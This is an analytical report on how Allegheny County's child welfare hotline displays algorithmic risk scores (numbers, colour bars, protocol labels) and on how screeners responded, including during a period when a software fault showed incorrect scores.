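# How the display of risk scores affects child welfare hotline screeners

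## Hotline screening, risk scores and anchoring

Child welfare agencies in the United States take reports of suspected abuse and neglect through telephone hotlines, and for most reports a staff member has to decide whether to send an investigator to the family. Agencies respond to about four million such calls a year, concerning about a tenth of the country's children, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), an account of a field experiment in Colorado. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began showing its hotline staff a risk score from a computer program, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), while they made this decision. Other agencies have since adopted similar programs.

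An agency that adopts a risk score also has to choose how to display it. The same prediction can appear as a number from 1 to 20, a colour, a phrase such as "high risk", or a label such as "mandatory screen-in" that amounts to an instruction. It is harder to establish whether these formats lead to the same decisions. The Colorado experiment, for instance, did not test this, because it varied whether workers saw a score and kept the format the same.

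### What a screener has to go on

A *referral* is a single report to the hotline, and it may concern several children. *Screening in* a referral means sending it for investigation, and *screening out* means closing it without one. In Allegheny, a call screener gathers the information and recommends what to do, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

A screener's information comes first from the caller, who may be a teacher, a police officer, a neighbour or an angry relative, and callers differ in how much they know. When Action for Child Protection reviewed 191 hotline assessments from Florida, its staff judged that 75 percent of the reports contained sufficient information. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed Allegheny's screeners and supervisors, who described "retaliation reports", in which parents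 report each other repeatedly during a dispute. A screener who suspects one has to consider the caller's motive when weighing the allegation.

Screeners also consult records. In Washington, DC, the child welfare agency's hotline policy (CFSA, 2020) lists the screener's duties as including researching agency records and checking other sources, such as family members. Allegheny County's screeners can search an unusually wide range of records. According to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS), they can look up child protection, mental health, drug and alcohol, and homelessness records for everyone connected with a report: the child, siblings, parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults at the address. Before the tool, the county could not ensure that two screeners gave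 the same record the same weight. A father's recent trouble with the courts might count towards an investigation in one case and be ignored in the next. Allegheny County DHS (2024) includes more consistent use of data among the tool's aims, along with missing fewer children in danger and intruding on fewer families where maltreatment is unlikely.

Hotline staff have little time for each screening decision. Grimon and Mills put it at "a matter of minutes", and Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or one every six or seven minutes. The manuscript *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload* uses data from an unnamed northeastern county where the intake office received about 42 calls a day, or just under three for each screener on duty. That is a small number, but any one of those calls can lead to a search through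 the histories of a whole household.

Pennsylvania law separates "child protective services" (CPS) reports, which allege abuse or severe neglect, from "general protective services" (GPS) reports, which cover the rest. A CPS report must go to investigation within 24 hours, and hotline staff have no discretion over it. CPS reports made up 17 percent of Allegheny's reports in 2015. Screeners use their judgment on GPS reports, and the score is meant to help them. Between April 2010 and May 2016, before the tool existed, the county screened out 52 percent of GPS reports. Staff can also order a field screen, a visit to check on the child before they decide, and the county's rules call for one when, for example, the allegations affect a child aged three or younger.

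Grimon and Mills describe how trainers in Colorado used the state's rules to warn workers against going by the score alone. State law requires an investigation when a caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history of contact with the agency and so tends to score low. The agency also should not investigate when what the caller describes falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history and will probably score high.

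### From a probability to a rank

In Colorado, and in Allegheny since the county revised its tool in December 2018, the model behind the score estimates the probability that the agency will remove the child from home and place the child in foster care within two years. Allegheny's original version also estimated the probability of another referral. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". That description is too loose, because the model predicts removal by the agency, and a child can be harmed without being removed.

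Screeners usually work from a *ventile*, one of 20 equal-sized groups, rather than from the probability itself. Suppose a developer has 20,000 past cases, one child each, and the model has given every child a probability of removal. The developer sorts the children from lowest to highest probability and divides them into 20 groups of 1,000. Children in the lowest group score 1, those in the next score 2, and so on up to 20. The developer then records the probabilities that separate the groups. When a new call comes in, the model calculates a probability for the child, and the software assigns the score of the group whose range it falls in.

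If the cutoff between scores of 19 and 20 were a predicted risk of 30 percent (an invented figure), a child at 29 percent would score 19 and a child at 31 percent would score 20, despite their nearly equal risk. A child at 70 percent would also score 20. The score ranks children by risk but doesn't show how much their risks differ.

The same gap in scores can represent very different increases in risk, particularly near the top of the scale. The Colorado tool put the probability of entering foster care within two years at less than 0.5 percent for a child scoring 1, 14 percent for a child scoring 15 and 48 percent for a child scoring 20. Risk therefore rises by about 14 percentage points between scores of 1 and 15, and by 34 points between 15 and 20. The risk at 20 is at least 3.4 times the risk at 10, rather than twice, because a child scoring 10 ranks below a child scoring 15 and so has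 a risk of at most 14 percent. A screener who reads 20 out of 20 as near-certainty is also wrong, because more than half of the children with that score do not enter foster care within two years.

When agencies use ventiles, they rank each child against old cases. In *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the AFST, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) notes that the county ranked a child it scored in 2021 against referrals made between 2010 and 2014. If the families referred to the hotline change, a score of 20 no longer means "the top 5 percent of this year's children".

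The other complication is that a referral often covers several children, and a display with room for only one score usually shows the highest. In a hypothetical example from the ACLU's audit, children aged 5, 10 and 15 score 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the five-year-old, but the screener sees 18. Taking the maximum also makes high scores more common. Each score is a ventile, so one child has a 5 percent chance of scoring 20. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 14 percent chance of showing a 20 (one minus 0.95 cubed). Siblings' scores tend to be similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but the ACLU still found household scores shifted well upwards. In the northeastern county, half of all referrals scored 15 or more.

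### From a rank to a colour or a word

The same 1-to-20 score could be shown as a colour band, with 1 to 7 green, 8 to 14 yellow and 15 to 20 red. These cutoffs are made up, but any others would have the same effects. A screener who sees only the colour can't tell a 15 from a 20, which in the Colorado figures is the difference between 14 percent and 48 percent. A 14 and a 15 look like different kinds of case, even though the scores are adjacent.

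Erasing small differences between scores still has some merit, because no model can really distinguish an 11 from a 12, and showing screeners the difference implies precision the model doesn't have. Caseworkers may already do some of this coarsening themselves. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and very low ones. If that is typical, replacing a 9 with a yellow band loses little useful information, but replacing a 20 with a red band loses more, because red also covers the 15s.

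A tier label, meaning a word or phrase in place of the number, drops what the colour drops and then brings in a meaning of its own. "High" is a word people already use, and they will supply their own sense of how likely a high risk is. Allegheny's developers checked their original four labels against past referrals, with these results:

| Label | Share of referrals | Foster care placement within two years | Screened in before the tool existed |
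|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 24% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 36% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 49% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 22.3% | 75% |

"High" here means a placement rate of about 9 percent. The name is sensible in that the rate is five times that of the "low" group, but a screener who took it to mean that placement was likely would be wrong about ten times in eleven. Its meaning can also change within a single model. To compare their work with Structured Decision Making, an older risk assessment used in California, the same developers regrouped the scores from their placement model into low, moderate, high and very high. Under that grouping, 16 percent of the "high" children went into placement. The rates differ because of where the developers drew the lines and which scores they used to draw them, and a screener can't tell either from the word.

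A screener who reads the label "mandatory screen-in" learns what the county wants done, but very little about the chance of anything happening to the child. Labels can also depend on facts that have nothing to do with the prediction. Under a later Allegheny rule, a household came under the "high-risk protocol" if anyone in it scored 18 or more and at least one child was under 16, so two families with identical scores could get different labels because their children were different ages.

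### Anchoring, automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Anchoring* is the effect of a previously seen number on a later judgment, beyond what the information in the number justifies. For example, a screener might see a risk score of 18 and call a case serious when she would otherwise have called it moderate. Some of that change may be reasonable, because the score summarises records she may not have had time to read, and only the rest is anchoring. Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, but this definition doesn't depend on the cause.

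*Automation bias* concerns the decision more than the estimate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes it as following a tool's recommendation without noticing or considering available information that would show it to be wrong. The bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a bad recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the tool raised no flag.

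Kawakami and colleagues heard about two cases in which Allegheny's staff avoided an error by not following the score. In the first, a family had a high score, apparently because the tool had counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The screener knew this and nothing else suggested immediate danger, so staff overrode the score. Investigating because of the high score would have been an error of commission. In the second, the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child, and the tool had no data on the visit. Staff screened the referral in. Closing it because of the low score would have been an error of omission.

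*Deference* means following the displayed score or label when one's own reading of the case points elsewhere, and it can occur without anchoring. A screener may see a mandatory label, remain as sure as before that the family poses no danger, and still send the referral for investigation because setting the label aside requires a supervisor's approval. This matters when comparing formats, because a number and an instruction might produce the same decision in different ways, and a remedy for one would do nothing about the other.

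*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to discount a tool after seeing it err, even when it remains more accurate than the person using it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier findings that people rely on a tool less after watching it repeat the same mistake, and that giving them some control over its output reduces this effect. An averse screener who sees one clearly wrong score of 20 might stop taking 20s seriously, including those that should worry her.

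De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly dealt with diagnosis, such as a pilot reading cockpit instruments, while research on aversion has mostly dealt with forecasts, where any forecaster will sometimes be wrong. Screening involves both, since the caller describes something that may already have happened and the score predicts the next two years, so screeners might show either tendency. According to the studies these researchers review, time pressure and complicated tasks, both common on a hotline, may increase over-reliance. Yet the data from the northeastern county don't show busy screeners simply following the score. The manuscript counts a decision as a deviation when staff screened out a referral scoring 15 or more or screened in one scoring less. Staff deviated 36 percent of the time, and more often on very busy and very quiet days. They turned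 away more high-scoring referrals when busy and accepted more low-scoring ones when quiet. They seem to have been managing their workload rather than showing either bias.

### Weight of advice

Researchers who study how people take advice often measure it with a ratio called the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose a screener reads a referral and, before seeing any score, rates the family's risk at 8 on the 1-to-20 scale. The tool then shows a score of 18, and she changes her rating to 13. She has moved 5 of the 10 points between her first rating and the tool's score, so her weight of advice is 5/10, or 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 8, and 1 if she had changed her rating to 18. A negative value would mean that she had moved away from the tool's score. If her first rating had been 18, the ratio would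 be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

How much weight a screener should give the tool's score depends on how accurate the tool is, so a high weight is not necessarily a sign of weakness. If the screener's own ratings typically miss the true position by 4 points and the tool's by 2, with neither leaning high or low and their errors unrelated, the best weight is the screener's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors, 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8. She should then have moved from 8 to 16. Her compromise of 13 split the difference, which looks balanced and independent-minded. Doing so every time would serve children worse than copying the tool, because the typical error would be about 2.2 points, compared with 2 for the tool alone and 1.8 for the best mixture.

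Real screeners and tools don't fully meet those assumptions. Both may draw on the same records, in which case their errors overlap and combining the two judgments cancels less of the error. But the screener also has evidence that the score lacks, because she has heard the caller, while the Colorado model doesn't use the current allegation and Allegheny's uses only its broad category. The right weight for the score also changes from call to call. In the case of the jailed father, it was close to zero, however accurate the AFST may be on average, because the screener knew that score rested on a person who wasn't there.

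A weight of 0.5 could therefore be too low for one referral and far too high for another, so the ratio alone can't distinguish anchoring from reasonable use of the score. To detect anchoring, a researcher has to know how much the score should have counted. One way is to show people a number that carries no information and see whether their judgments move towards it. Agreement with the score is even weaker evidence, because screeners might have made the same decision without it. In Allegheny's historical data, from before the mandatory label existed, staff had screened in 75 percent of the referrals that would have received it.

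Calculating the ratio also requires a first judgment, made before the advice arrives and on the same scale as the advice. Allegheny's procedure meets the timing requirement, since screeners assign risk and safety ratings before they run the tool. In the northeastern county, though, screeners rate risk as high, medium or low, and the difference between one of those ratings and a numerical score such as 18 can't be calculated.

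## The Allegheny display: number, thermometer and labels

After an Allegheny screener enters her own risk and safety ratings, she can open the AFST score with one click in the county's case management system. The county has changed the display several times since August 2016, using a number, a thermometer, a coloured bar and a series of labels. Since late 2018, some of the labels have appeared instead of the number.

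### Version 1: one number from several

The first version, in use until November 2018, contained two models. The placement model estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened the referral in. The re-referral model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the referral out. Each model gave every child on the referral a ventile from 1 to 20, so a referral with two children produced four scores, but the screener saw only the highest.

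Allegheny County DHS gives an example of the old rule in its methodology for version 2. For a referral with two children, the placement model gives the older child a 12 and the younger a 7, while the re-referral model gives them 15 and 11. The screen shows 15, the highest of the four scores.

A screener who saw the score of 15 could not tell which child it belonged to, that the highest placement score in the family was 12, or that the 15 predicted another phone call rather than a removal. The difference between a call and a removal matters because repeated calls can come from a custody dispute. The county later gave this as one reason for dropping the re-referral model. It also said that the model tended to overrepresent Black children and that staff often saw little to investigate in calls with high scores. When researchers compared both sets of scores with hospital records of children's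 injuries, the re-referral scores added nothing to the placement scores.

Showing the highest score among siblings makes sense because the screener makes one decision for the whole referral, and an average could hide one child's serious risk if three siblings are at low risk. But that reasoning doesn't justify taking the higher of two different predictions, because a 15 for re-referral and a 15 for placement measure different risks.

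The number came with a label of low, medium, high or mandatory screen-in. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), "low" covered scores from 1 to 9 and "high" covered 15 to 20, so the family in the example would have counted as high. The mandatory label depended only on the placement score, which had to be at least 18.

A family with a lower number could therefore get a stronger label. Suppose one family's highest scores were 20 for re-referral and 12 for placement. The screener saw a 20 and the word "high". Another family scored 18 on both models, and the screener saw an 18 with an extra alert reading "mandatory screen-in". She couldn't tell from the number and the class alone why the lower number came with the stronger instruction. The alert was also hard to reconcile with the three-hour training course, where trainers told staff that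 the tool did not mandate the agency's response to any referral.

The county did not score a referral when it held only basic details, such as age and address, for everyone involved. In April 2017, about 10 percent of referrals had no score.

### The thermometer

Version 1 displayed the score on a picture of a thermometer. Hornby Zeller Associates, in *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), reported what screeners thought of it. The county had hired this consulting firm to evaluate how it introduced the tool. In September 2016, about two months after the launch, 16 of the 21 screeners answered the firm's survey:

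| How helpful is the thermometer? | Screeners |
|---|---|
| Very helpful | 3 |
| Somewhat helpful | 4 |
| No opinion | 6 |
| Helpful to a limited degree | 1 |
| Not helpful at all | 2 |

Seven of the ten screeners with an opinion found the thermometer somewhat or very helpful. The evaluation's executive summary reverses this result, stating that 70 percent found it of little or no help. The evaluation's main text and the county's list of questions and answers both report the figures correctly.

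Screeners who liked the thermometer found it straightforward and easy to read, and one, a self-described visual learner, liked everything about it. Critics wanted a larger number and a better colour scheme (Hornby Zeller don't record the colours). One screener thought a number alone would be enough. In the follow-up survey in early 2017, 15 of 18 screeners said the score was mostly or always clearly displayed.

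This evidence only covers whether staff found the thermometer pleasant and easy to read. Nobody compared screeners who saw the thermometer with screeners who saw only a number, so the survey can't show whether the thermometer changed any decisions.

The same surveys show that a clear display did not ensure that screeners used the score. In the follow-up, 17 of the 18 screeners agreed that they understood what the score predicted, but only nine were confident that it assessed risk accurately. Thirteen occasionally saw scores that seemed wrong to them, and two saw such scores a moderate amount of the time. For non-mandatory referrals, seven mostly or always used the score to inform their recommendation, while five rarely or never did. Three who did not use it said they had made up their minds before running the tool.

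Some of the county's other staff doubted that everyone read the number correctly. One told Hornby Zeller Associates that the score's independence from the current allegations "needs to be said often because people forget." Another pointed to the word "risk". Child welfare staff were used to it meaning an imminent danger of serious harm, but the tool used it for events over the next two years. A screener with the older meaning in mind could read "high" as a warning of immediate danger. A number can also mislead people, but it doesn't carry an existing professional meaning as "high risk" does.

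### Version 2: labels in place of the number

The county switched to a new model and a new screen on 29 November 2018. It dropped the re-referral model, and the number now came from the highest placement score on the referral. The developers had also added the type of allegation to the model, because screeners had asked for it and trusted the score more with it included. A score of 15 therefore no longer meant the same thing as before. Partly to remind staff of this, the county changed the look of the screen, which now showed the number on a horizontal bar that ran from green at 1 to red at 20.

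For many referrals, though, the screener saw a label instead of the number. If any child on the referral scored 18 or more and at least one child was under 16, the label read "High-Risk Protocol, High-Risk and Children Under Age 16 on Referral". If no child scored above 10 and all of them were at least 12, it read "Low-Risk Protocol, Low-Risk and All Children Age 12+ on Referral" and appeared with a recommendation to screen out. Each protocol also set a default decision, which a supervisor could override.

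Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, confirm that the screener sees the protocol's name "instead of a numeric score". They also give the date of a later change, on 26 October 2019, when the county widened the low-risk rule. The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| In use from | Source of the number | Label in favour of screening in | Label in favour of screening out | Number shown with these labels? |
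|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Highest score from either model | Mandatory screen-in: placement score of 18 or more | None | Yes |
| November 2018 | Highest placement score | High-risk protocol: 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or younger | Low-risk protocol: 10 or less, with all children 12 or older | No |
| October 2019 | Highest placement score | High-risk protocol, as before | Low-risk protocol: 12 or less, with all children 7 or older | No |

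The county's written rule for version 2 includes 16-year-olds, but the label on the screen and the county's 2024 summary refer to children under 16.

Changes in these rules can move a family from high-risk to low-risk even when nothing about the family has changed. Suppose that the children in the family with the displayed score of 15 are 8 and 10 years old, and that the new model gives them the same placement scores as the old one, 12 and 7. Under version 1, the screener sees a 15 and the word "high". In December 2018, she sees a 12, which the screen classes as "medium". From late October 2019, she sees only the low-risk label, with no number.

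Since that last change, the scores shown as numbers have mostly been in the middle of the range. Scores from 13 to 17 always appear. A score of 18 or more appears only if all the children are older teenagers, so screeners rarely see a number at the red end of the bar. A score of 12 or less appears only if at least one child is under seven, so a screener who sees a 6 can tell that the referral involves a young child.

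At first the two labels replaced the number on about 28 percent of referrals. After the county widened the low-risk rule, about 34 percent of children in GPS reports were in households that came under either protocol, according to figures from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince. If hotline screeners disregard middling scores, as the caseworkers Wildeman studied did, Allegheny now shows them the number mainly when they are least likely to use it.

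The labels discard information, since a screener can't tell from the screen whether a high-risk label stands for an 18 or a 20. The county may not mind this, because it wants consistent decisions at the extremes and judgment in the middle. In the developers' test data, about 55 percent of referrals with a child scoring 20 led to a foster care placement within two years. For the whole high-risk group the figure was lower, at 43 percent in the text of Allegheny County DHS's methodology and 48 percent in its table. About 8 percent of low-risk referrals also led to a placement. These rates come from referrals that the county had investigated, so they are probably higher than the rates for all calls.

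In an April 2024 summary, Allegheny County DHS still described three screens, one with the number, one with the high-risk label and one with the low-risk label. The thresholds were the same as in October 2019, apart from the confusion over 16-year-olds. The county's current web page describes the score as a likelihood of harm within two years but doesn't describe the screen, so the display may have changed since April 2024. The summary also lists Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties as users of similar tools, but it doesn't show what their screeners see. The screen in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial showed a number with no instruction.

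### Why an ordinary referral looks high

On the scale from 1 to 20, the average score for individual children in the data used to build it is 10.5. Anyone who sees the scale is likely to take 10 or 11 as the middle, but the screener sees the highest score on the referral, and the average of those is higher. Allegheny County DHS reports that when the developers of version 1 calculated the scores past referrals would have received, the average for each year from 2010 to 2016 fell between 13.0 and 13.5. A score of 13 is therefore ordinary for a referral, even though it ranks a child above 60 percent of children.

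It takes very few scores to produce this effect. If a referral has *n* scores and they are unrelated to each other, the average of the highest one is:

average highest score = 20 − [(1/20)ⁿ + (2/20)ⁿ + … + (19/20)ⁿ]

The first term in the brackets is the chance that all *n* scores are at or below 1, the second is the chance that all are at or below 2, and so on. The formula gives 10.5 for one score, 13.8 for two, and 16.5 for four, as in the county's example of two children and two models. The real average was lower because siblings tend to have similar scores, and a child who ranks high on one model will often rank high on the other.

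Dropping the re-referral model removed one source of this inflation, but the county still took the maximum across siblings. Under version 2, scores of 18 to 20 are defined to cover 15 percent of children, yet 24 percent of referrals qualified for the high-risk label, even though the label also requires a child of a certain age. The class names have the same problem. In the period that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince studied, which began in October 2019, just over half of the children in GPS reports were in households that the tool classed as "high" or placed under the high-risk protocol. Large families count for more in that figure because it measures children rather than referrals, but a screener who takes "high" to mean "unusual" will still often be wrong.

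The coloured bar probably makes this worse. A score of 13 sits almost two thirds of the way from green to red, so an average referral looks worrying. Experienced screeners may learn to adjust for this, but those who work on the hotline only occasionally have less chance to do so. The county could fix the problem without changing the model by ranking each referral's highest score against the highest scores on other referrals, which would put an ordinary referral in the middle of the scale.

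### A score without reasons

Version 1 gave screeners a little help in understanding a score by displaying automatically generated text that listed the service areas in which the tool had found records. The evaluators' survey called this text "Mad Libs", after the fill-in-the-blanks game. Of the 16 screeners in the first survey, eight said that they searched the county's records every time or almost every time after reading it. One screener wanted it to also include the family's child welfare history. The list did not by itself explain the score, and Hornby Zeller Associates give no indication that the text showed how much each record had raised or lowered it.

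Several years later, screeners interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues still did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, according to Allegheny County DHS. Some ran it again with slightly different information to see how the score changed, and one asked a researcher to explain the system. This seems to conflict with the 2017 follow-up survey, in which 16 of 18 screeners said they understood the content of the data sources. However, the model and some of the staff had changed by the time of the interviews, and a screener could also know that the tool used jail records without knowing how much weight it gave them.

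The developers had a serious reason to be wary of explaining scores. They chose the 112 variables in Version 1 for how well they predicted together. When two variables carry much the same information, a model of this kind may keep one and drop the other, so the weight on the remaining variable is a poor guide to its importance. The developers warned that even researchers could not interpret the list of variables and weights. A screen that gave "the top three reasons" for a score would look like an account of what was wrong in the family, but it might only reflect which variables were in the model.

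Even the direction of an effect can be hard to convey. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. The effect of a service depended on who had received it, its type, its length and how recent it was. A screener who saw "public benefits" on a list of reasons could easily assume that they had raised the score when they had lowered it. She may also count a fact twice. Screeners usually search the records before running the tool, so she may already have given weight to a father's time in jail when the screen lists it as a reason for the score.

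But a screener needs to know something about what went into a score to notice when it is wrong. In the case of the jailed father, staff happened to guess a plausible cause of the high score. Another screener might have missed it, or blamed a record that had not affected the score. The county later added a function for reporting scores that seem wrong or surprising, but the screen does not show the reasons for a score, so staff have little to go on except their own sense of what it should have been.

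Screeners also trusted the tool somewhat less because it gave no reasons for its scores. In its 2024 summary, the county accepts that screeners' limited knowledge of the AFST undermined their confidence in it. This is less of a problem at agencies that use Structured Decision Making, because workers enter the answers themselves and so know what went into the result. The county objects, with some justification, that such tools are short, partly subjective and easy to fill in wrongly.

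The display could have included explanations with almost no loss of accuracy. For version 2, the developers compared several kinds of model, including a random forest, which combines the results of hundreds of decision trees and is very difficult to explain. They measured how often each model gave a higher score to a referral that led to placement than to one that did not. The rate was 76.3 percent for the random forest and 76.0 percent for the model the county adopted, which adds up weighted variables. With a weighted sum, a program can list the terms that contributed most to a score, although the developers' warning about how to interpret them still applies.

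The practical obstacles were larger, at least in version 1. Screeners complained that the tool was slow and sometimes timed out before it produced a score. The county's analysts struggled to trace errors because the system did not store enough of its intermediate calculations.

The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of explanation. The developers' warning applies to a ranking of causes. It applies much less to a list of whose records the tool used and what kind they were. Such a list would have been enough to show a screener that the tool had used the jailed father's records. The text on the version 1 screen was already close to this. Nobody has tested in Allegheny whether a fuller list would help screeners catch more wrong scores or just give them more reasons to believe the number.

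## When Allegheny screeners saw wrong scores

From the launch of the AFST in August 2016 until 1 February 2019, a software fault put incorrect data into the calculation, so the score Allegheny's screeners saw often differed from the one the model should have produced. The screeners didn't know about the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically have run this as an experiment on a live hotline, but the fault let researchers study afterwards what trained staff did when the displayed score was wrong.

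### Zeros in place of records

The AFST queries the county's databases when the screener asks for a score. During the fault, some queries returned a zero instead of a count or a "yes". The missing data included parts of families' history with the child welfare agency. Suppose a child should score 17, largely because the agency has investigated the family four times. If the query returns zero investigations, the model scores the family as if it were new to the agency, and the screener might see a 12 (both scores are invented). She would have no reason to suspect an error, since 12 is close to the average for a referral.

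Researchers call the number that the screener saw the *shown score*, and the number later recalculated from corrected data the *assessed score*. In a longer paper from 2022, De-Arteaga and colleagues give counts for 10,946 referrals between August 2016 and December 2017, which add up as follows:

| Shown score compared with assessed score | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
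| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Fewer than a quarter of these referrals showed the right score, but most of the errors were small, and only 10 percent of referrals were off by more than five points. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the scores shown in a slightly later period were about one point too low on average.

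Some scores were too high even though the fault wiped out records. One likely reason is that some records lower a score, as public benefits did for many Allegheny families, so losing them raises it. The recalculation also reflected changes unrelated to the fault. Between the call and the recalculation, staff might have identified a different adult as the alleged perpetrator, and the model would then have used that adult's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores less than the zeros did.

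In the early 2017 survey by Hornby Zeller Associates, 15 of 18 screeners said they at least occasionally saw scores that seemed wrong to them. At the time, they could easily have attributed this to the ordinary limits of prediction rather than to an underlying fault.

Two other problems affected scores in the same period. Until the end of November 2016, the tool could not properly score children with no earlier records, and newborns appeared with a score of 0. The county's data had also drifted from the data the developers used to build the model, because public benefits data and the classification of behavioural health diagnoses had changed over time. Allegheny County DHS gives this as its reason for leaving public benefits and most behavioural health variables out of version 2. Recalculating a score from complete records would not necessarily correct for the drift, so even the assessed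 scores may be slightly inaccurate.

The Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that the county confirmed to reporters in 2022 that, for more than two years, the tool had sometimes shown scores that were too low or too high. The county said it had since fixed the problem. Neither the county nor the press appears to have documented a later period of wrong scores. The AP story mentions no other episode, and neither does Allegheny County DHS's current web page about the tool, but the page is weak evidence because it also leaves out the fault the county has admitted.

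### Referrals with the same number on the screen

A screener who simply follows the display will treat two referrals alike if both show a 12, whatever scores they should have had. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues used this fact to test for automation bias. They had data on 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, which covered 19 months before the launch and 17 after it. They left out referrals without a score, as well as those that screeners couldn't decide because the law required an investigation or the county already had one open.

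The researchers grouped the referrals by shown score and checked whether staff treated wrong scores differently from correct ones. For shown scores of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of the referrals whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the others. They screened in about 30 percent of the referrals with the lowest shown scores, but very few of those with the lowest assessed scores. Staff were apparently reacting to something the shown scores did not reflect.

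A *corrective override* is a decision that departs from a displayed score when that score is wrong. To check whether these overrides were sensible, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at what happened after staff screened a referral in. A social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case, which the county calls accepting the family for service. Among screened-in referrals with shown scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of those whose score was too low and only 15 percent of the others. Acceptance is another agency decision and doesn't prove that a child was in danger. But it follows a home visit, and the difference in acceptance rates suggests that the screeners had good reasons for going against the score.

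These comparisons don't adjust for what the caller alleged, which could explain much of the difference. To adjust for it, Cheng and Chouldechova used a linear probability model to estimate the chance of a screen-in for 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018, all of which had both scores. At the same shown score, staff were 27 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral whose score was too low than one whose score was correct. Adjusting for the month and the supervisor reduced the difference to 16 points. Also adjusting for the allegations, the ages of the people involved and other facts about the referral reduced it to 12.

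In the same adjusted model, the difference for scores that were too high was much smaller and in the other direction. Staff were 3.7 percentage points less likely to screen in these referrals than correctly scored ones with the same displayed score.

The remaining 12 points must reflect something the regression did not adjust for. It left out most of the history in the county's databases, such as jail and behavioural health records, which screeners could look up. It also left out anything screeners heard on the phone but did not enter as data, such as the caller's tone or background noise.

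### Referrals that should have shown the same number

A screener can correct for a wrong score and still be influenced by it. Suppose the Adamses' records justify a score of 17, but screeners see a 12. The Browns have a correct 12 and the Clarks have a correct 17. Suppose also that screeners screen in 40 percent of families like the Browns, 70 percent of families like the Clarks and 55 percent of families like the Adamses. The rate for families like the Adamses would be higher than the Browns' because screeners corrected for some of the error, and lower than the Clarks' because the wrong score still influenced them.

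In this invented case, the Adamses and the Browns have the same displayed score, so the 15-point difference between them shows that staff used other information. The score still influenced staff, because the Adamses also differ by 15 points from the Clarks, whose records are equally worrying. Staff therefore corrected only half of the error. Someone who compared only the Adamses with the Browns would see the corrective overrides but miss the families who were not investigated because their score was wrong.

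The 2022 paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues makes the comparison between the Adamses and the Clarks. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 23,626 referrals, 12,680 from before the launch and 10,946 from after it. They held the assessed score constant and adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. If the shown score influenced staff and the families were otherwise alike, staff should have screened in fewer of the referrals whose shown scores were too low, making the coefficient for those referrals negative.

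For scores that were too low, the coefficient was 0.530 (95 percent confidence interval 0.419 to 0.642), so the odds of a screen-in were about 1.7 times as high as for a correctly scored referral with the same assessed score. For scores that were too high, the coefficient was 0.174 (0.071 to 0.277), so the odds were about 1.2 times as high. In a linear version of the model, these differences were about 9 and 2 percentage points.

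Staff investigated families like the Adamses more often than families like the Clarks. A falsely reassuring score seems unlikely to have caused that. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the families were not alike, and that those whose shown scores were too low were in more danger than even their assessed scores indicated. Outcomes after screen-in support this explanation. Among screened-in families with the same assessed score, those whose shown score was too low had about 2.8 times the odds of being accepted for service or having a closed case reopened.

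The way the fault worked may explain this. A faulty query that returns zero is wrong only for families that have records. Referrals with scores that were too low would therefore tend to involve families with long histories, and screeners may rightly worry about such families more than the model's weights allow for.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested directly whether the errors were random. They trained two models to predict the difference between the shown and assessed scores from the other data on each referral, and both did much better than guessing. The researchers could not address this by finding out how staff treated the same kinds of families before anyone saw a score. They would have had to calculate the wrong scores that the fault would have given to referrals from 2015 and early 2016, and neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault.

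Cheng and Chouldechova found another sign that the errors were not random. Shown scores were more likely to be too high on referrals about white children than on those about Black children, so during the fault the same score did not mean the same thing, on average, for white and Black families. Among referrals with the same shown score, those about Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to be screened in. The difference fell to 0.2 points once the researchers accounted for whether each score was too low, correct or too high, which suggests that the score errors explained most of the gap, rather than bias among screeners. The researchers do not conclude that race plays no part in child welfare decisions, since the records behind the scores may themselves be biased.

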